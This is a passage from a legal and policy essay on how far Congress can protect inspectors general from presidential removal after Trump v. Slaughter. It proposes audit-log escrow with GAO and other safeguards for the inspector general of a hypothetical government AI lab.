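| Protection | Effect on the president | Prospects after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| Good cause needed to remove a Senate-confirmed IG (no such law now) | Forbids some removals | Very poor |
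| Good cause needed to remove an IG whom an agency head appoints | Forbids some removals lower down | Fair, but the government contests it |
| 30 days' notice with reasons | Delays removal | Doubtful |
| Limits on who may serve as acting IG | Narrows the choice of a temporary successor | Good |
| Duties to report to Congress | None on removal | Good, though presidents have objected |

Three days after the firings, Goldsmith (2025), a Harvard law professor, argued that they were probably lawful because the notice rule was probably unconstitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, contrasted his view with that of Washington Post columnist Ruth Marcus, who called the firings "blatantly illegal". One of the dismissed IGs, Eric Soskin of the Transportation Department, supported the president in court. In a brief that America First Legal helped to file, he argued that at-will removal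 keeps officials accountable to an elected president and that no exception covers IGs.

*Slaughter* strengthens that side. If Congress cannot "saddle" a president with an official he cannot work with, it is hard to see why it could do so for 30 days. Supporters of the notice rule can reply that it leaves the decision with the president and only makes him explain it to the legislature that created and funds the office. Reyes found that Trump had broken the rule but did not decide whether it was valid. Congress could probably keep most of the rule's benefit by requiring the reasons on the day of the removal, which would not delay it.

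Duties to report are less closely tied to the president's removal power. The Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies must follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Still, when Trump signed a pandemic relief law in 2020, he said he would not read it as allowing a new special IG to report to Congress without presidential supervision. A president who took that view of an AI lab's IG could order her to send her reports to the White House first. She would then have to choose between following the order and following the statute, knowing he could dismiss her.

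Officials not appointed by the president have fared better in court so far. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior officer, when a department head appoints them. Baker and colleagues describe the first ruling on this after *Slaughter*, in which Judge Michael Nachmanoff held that *Perkins* still protected Mary Comans, the dismissed chief financial officer of FEMA. In October 2026, Furman (2026) also ruled against the administration in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. The administration had dismissed a career prosecutor, citing Article II of the Constitution, the source of the president's powers, and "the laws of the United States" without naming any. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported a further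 case going ahead on December 4.

The government reads *Perkins* as covering only officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. That reading has some support in the wording of *Slaughter*, which refers throughout to the president's "subordinates". Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, thinks the ruling reaches only the most senior officers, but concedes that the majority never drew that line. Baker and colleagues argue that protecting an inferior officer does not reduce the president's control, because a superior can always override the officer's decisions. That argument is weaker for an IG, since the IG Act bars most agency heads from stopping an audit. An IG's defenders could answer that she gives no orders for a superior to override.

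Congress could most plausibly protect an AI lab's IG from dismissal if the lab's director appointed her, but the director may be the person she needs to investigate.

### Stopping an audit without firing anyone

When an IG's post falls vacant, the deputy normally takes over, but the president may instead choose a senior employee from any IG's office. By September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices this way, according to Government Executive. One was René Rocque at Education, who had told Congress that the department was withholding records from her. Goldsmith considers the limits on replacements the part of the 2022 law with real force, but while they keep out a campaign lawyer, they allow a cooperative auditor from another agency. To fill the post permanently, the president needs only the Senate's consent. The Senate has confirmed Cheryl Mason as IG for Veterans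 Affairs, although she had been a senior adviser to the department's secretary.

A new IG could then lawfully drop the audit, because the IG Act leaves the choice of work to the IG's judgment. The IG could do this without calling it a cancellation, by moving staff to other projects while the draft waited for another review. Semiannual reports must describe audits that closed without publication, but that rule does not cover an audit that never formally closes, and the new IG writes the report. It is therefore hard to know how often this happens.

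The White House can also weaken the institutions that IGs share. It withheld CIGIE's money when the fiscal year began on October 1, 2025, and the council's website Oversight.gov, which collects IG reports from across the government, went offline along with the sites of several smaller OIGs. Two Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected, and the administration later released part of the money. The individual offices kept their own budgets, so audits could continue. But reports have less effect when the public can't find them, and whistleblowers who find a hotline page offline may not try again.

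### Complaints against inspectors general

IGs can abuse their own positions, and a president sometimes has good reason to remove one. CIGIE's Integrity Committee, made up mostly of IGs, investigates complaints against IGs and their senior staff. In 2024, after a multiyear inquiry, it found that Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, had misled the Senate during his confirmation and had spent about $1.4 million on an outside investigation meant to retaliate against former colleagues. It recommended that the president consider action up to removal.

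Presidents Biden and Trump both left Cuffari in office, though Trump removed 17 other IGs without accusing any of them of a specific fault. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive, but offered no findings like those against Cuffari. This suggests that misconduct has little to do with which IGs lose their jobs. Cuffari's record is not a reason to dismiss his later complaints about access, since they rest on dated requests and letters that Congress can check. It does weaken the case for taking an IG at her word.

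The Integrity Committee is slow, its members judge their own colleagues, and its staff depend on the CIGIE money that the White House withheld. A lab's IG would need stronger oversight, because she would hold a copy of what thousands of officials had asked a model and could leak a rival's prompts or search only one party's. The system that stores this copy should record every search her staff make, and GAO should review those records once or twice a year.

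### Arrangements that do not depend on one official

Congress may not be able to protect a Senate-confirmed IG, but it could protect the people under her. If she were removed, the lab's statute could pass every open audit of partisan or personal use to a career deputy, whom the president could remove only for cause. The deputy would have to finish each audit or give both parties' committee leaders written reasons for closing it. The Comans ruling suggests that this protection could survive in court. But FEMA dismissed Comans in February 2025 and she didn't win her ruling until July 2026, so a ruling for a deputy removed in October would probably come long after the election.

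The deputy and the audit team would also need the courage to continue. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5 percent of federal employees were confident they could report a suspected violation of law without retaliation. In 2024, 72 percent said they could do so without fear of reprisal. The surveys worded the question differently and may have reached different people, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

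Officials need less courage to send a report when the law requires it automatically. The 2022 law already requires whoever takes over from a removed IG to send Congress a list of the office's open work within 15 days. If the president removed the lab's IG on October 14, the list would be due on October 29, in time for committee members to ask about it before the vote. But the list gives only the subject and scope of each audit and the type of offense in each investigation, so Congress would learn that there was an audit of the models' use but not about the 248 searches.

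Congress could go further and require the OIG to deposit its encrypted working papers with GAO each month, for committee leaders of both parties to open if the IG is removed. Since drafts may accuse innocent people, the leaders should have to keep them confidential until the deputy has finished the audit or tried to close it. A president could object that the papers belong to the executive branch. Congress would answer that it is only receiving the material sooner than the IG would have reported it.

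The evidence also needs to be kept outside the lab. The OIG's nightly copy of the log would not be enough, because a compliant acting IG would control it. A second full copy should therefore be kept somewhere the president has no authority. GAO is safer than the National Archives, because only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, whereas Trump dismissed the Archivist in February 2025. Opening the copy could require two of three keys, held separately by the OIG, GAO and a federal court, to protect the officials whose prompts it contained.

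Giving GAO its own access to the lab is the most promising of these ideas in principle. *Slaughter* does not threaten it, because the opinion expressly allows Congress to have agencies that help with its own work. In 2026, however, the Executive Office of the President and many agencies did not give GAO the information it requested about DOGE staff. A lab that did the same could easily withhold information until after an election.

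Unlike an IG, GAO has a statutory right to sue an agency for records. It must first send a formal demand and report the refusal, which takes at least 40 days. It cannot sue over activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and the White House can block a suit by certifying that disclosing certain internal or law enforcement records would seriously impair the government's work. GAO sued in 2002 for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, but a federal judge dismissed the case because GAO had suffered no injury of its own, and GAO did not appeal. An agency's lawyers could now also cite *Slaughter*, which describes the power to seek relief in court on the government's behalf as a core executive function. GAO could reply that it would be suing to inform Congress, not to enforce a law against anyone, but a court might take a year or more to decide.

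Nearly all the refusals in 2026 were failures to answer a request. If GAO had a read-only login from the day the lab opened, it wouldn't need to make requests, and the lab would have to visibly shut it out. Homeland Security did that to its own inspector general, so the login would need some protection that doesn't depend on a court.

The lab's gateway could be built to stop accepting new tasks if the system holding the outside copy has not confirmed receiving records for, say, 72 hours. A director who cut off GAO would also cut off the lab's own users, and would have to explain the outage to them as well as to Congress. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar legal device, a quorum rule that stops a commission from acting when too few members are in office.

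Military users would object that a broken cable could halt their work, and that an enemy might cut it. They should be able to override the stop for a few days at a time, if a named officer signs the order and the system sends a notice to GAO and both parties' committee leaders. A determined president could still order engineers to remove the mechanism, but removing it would take several people, all of whom would know its purpose.
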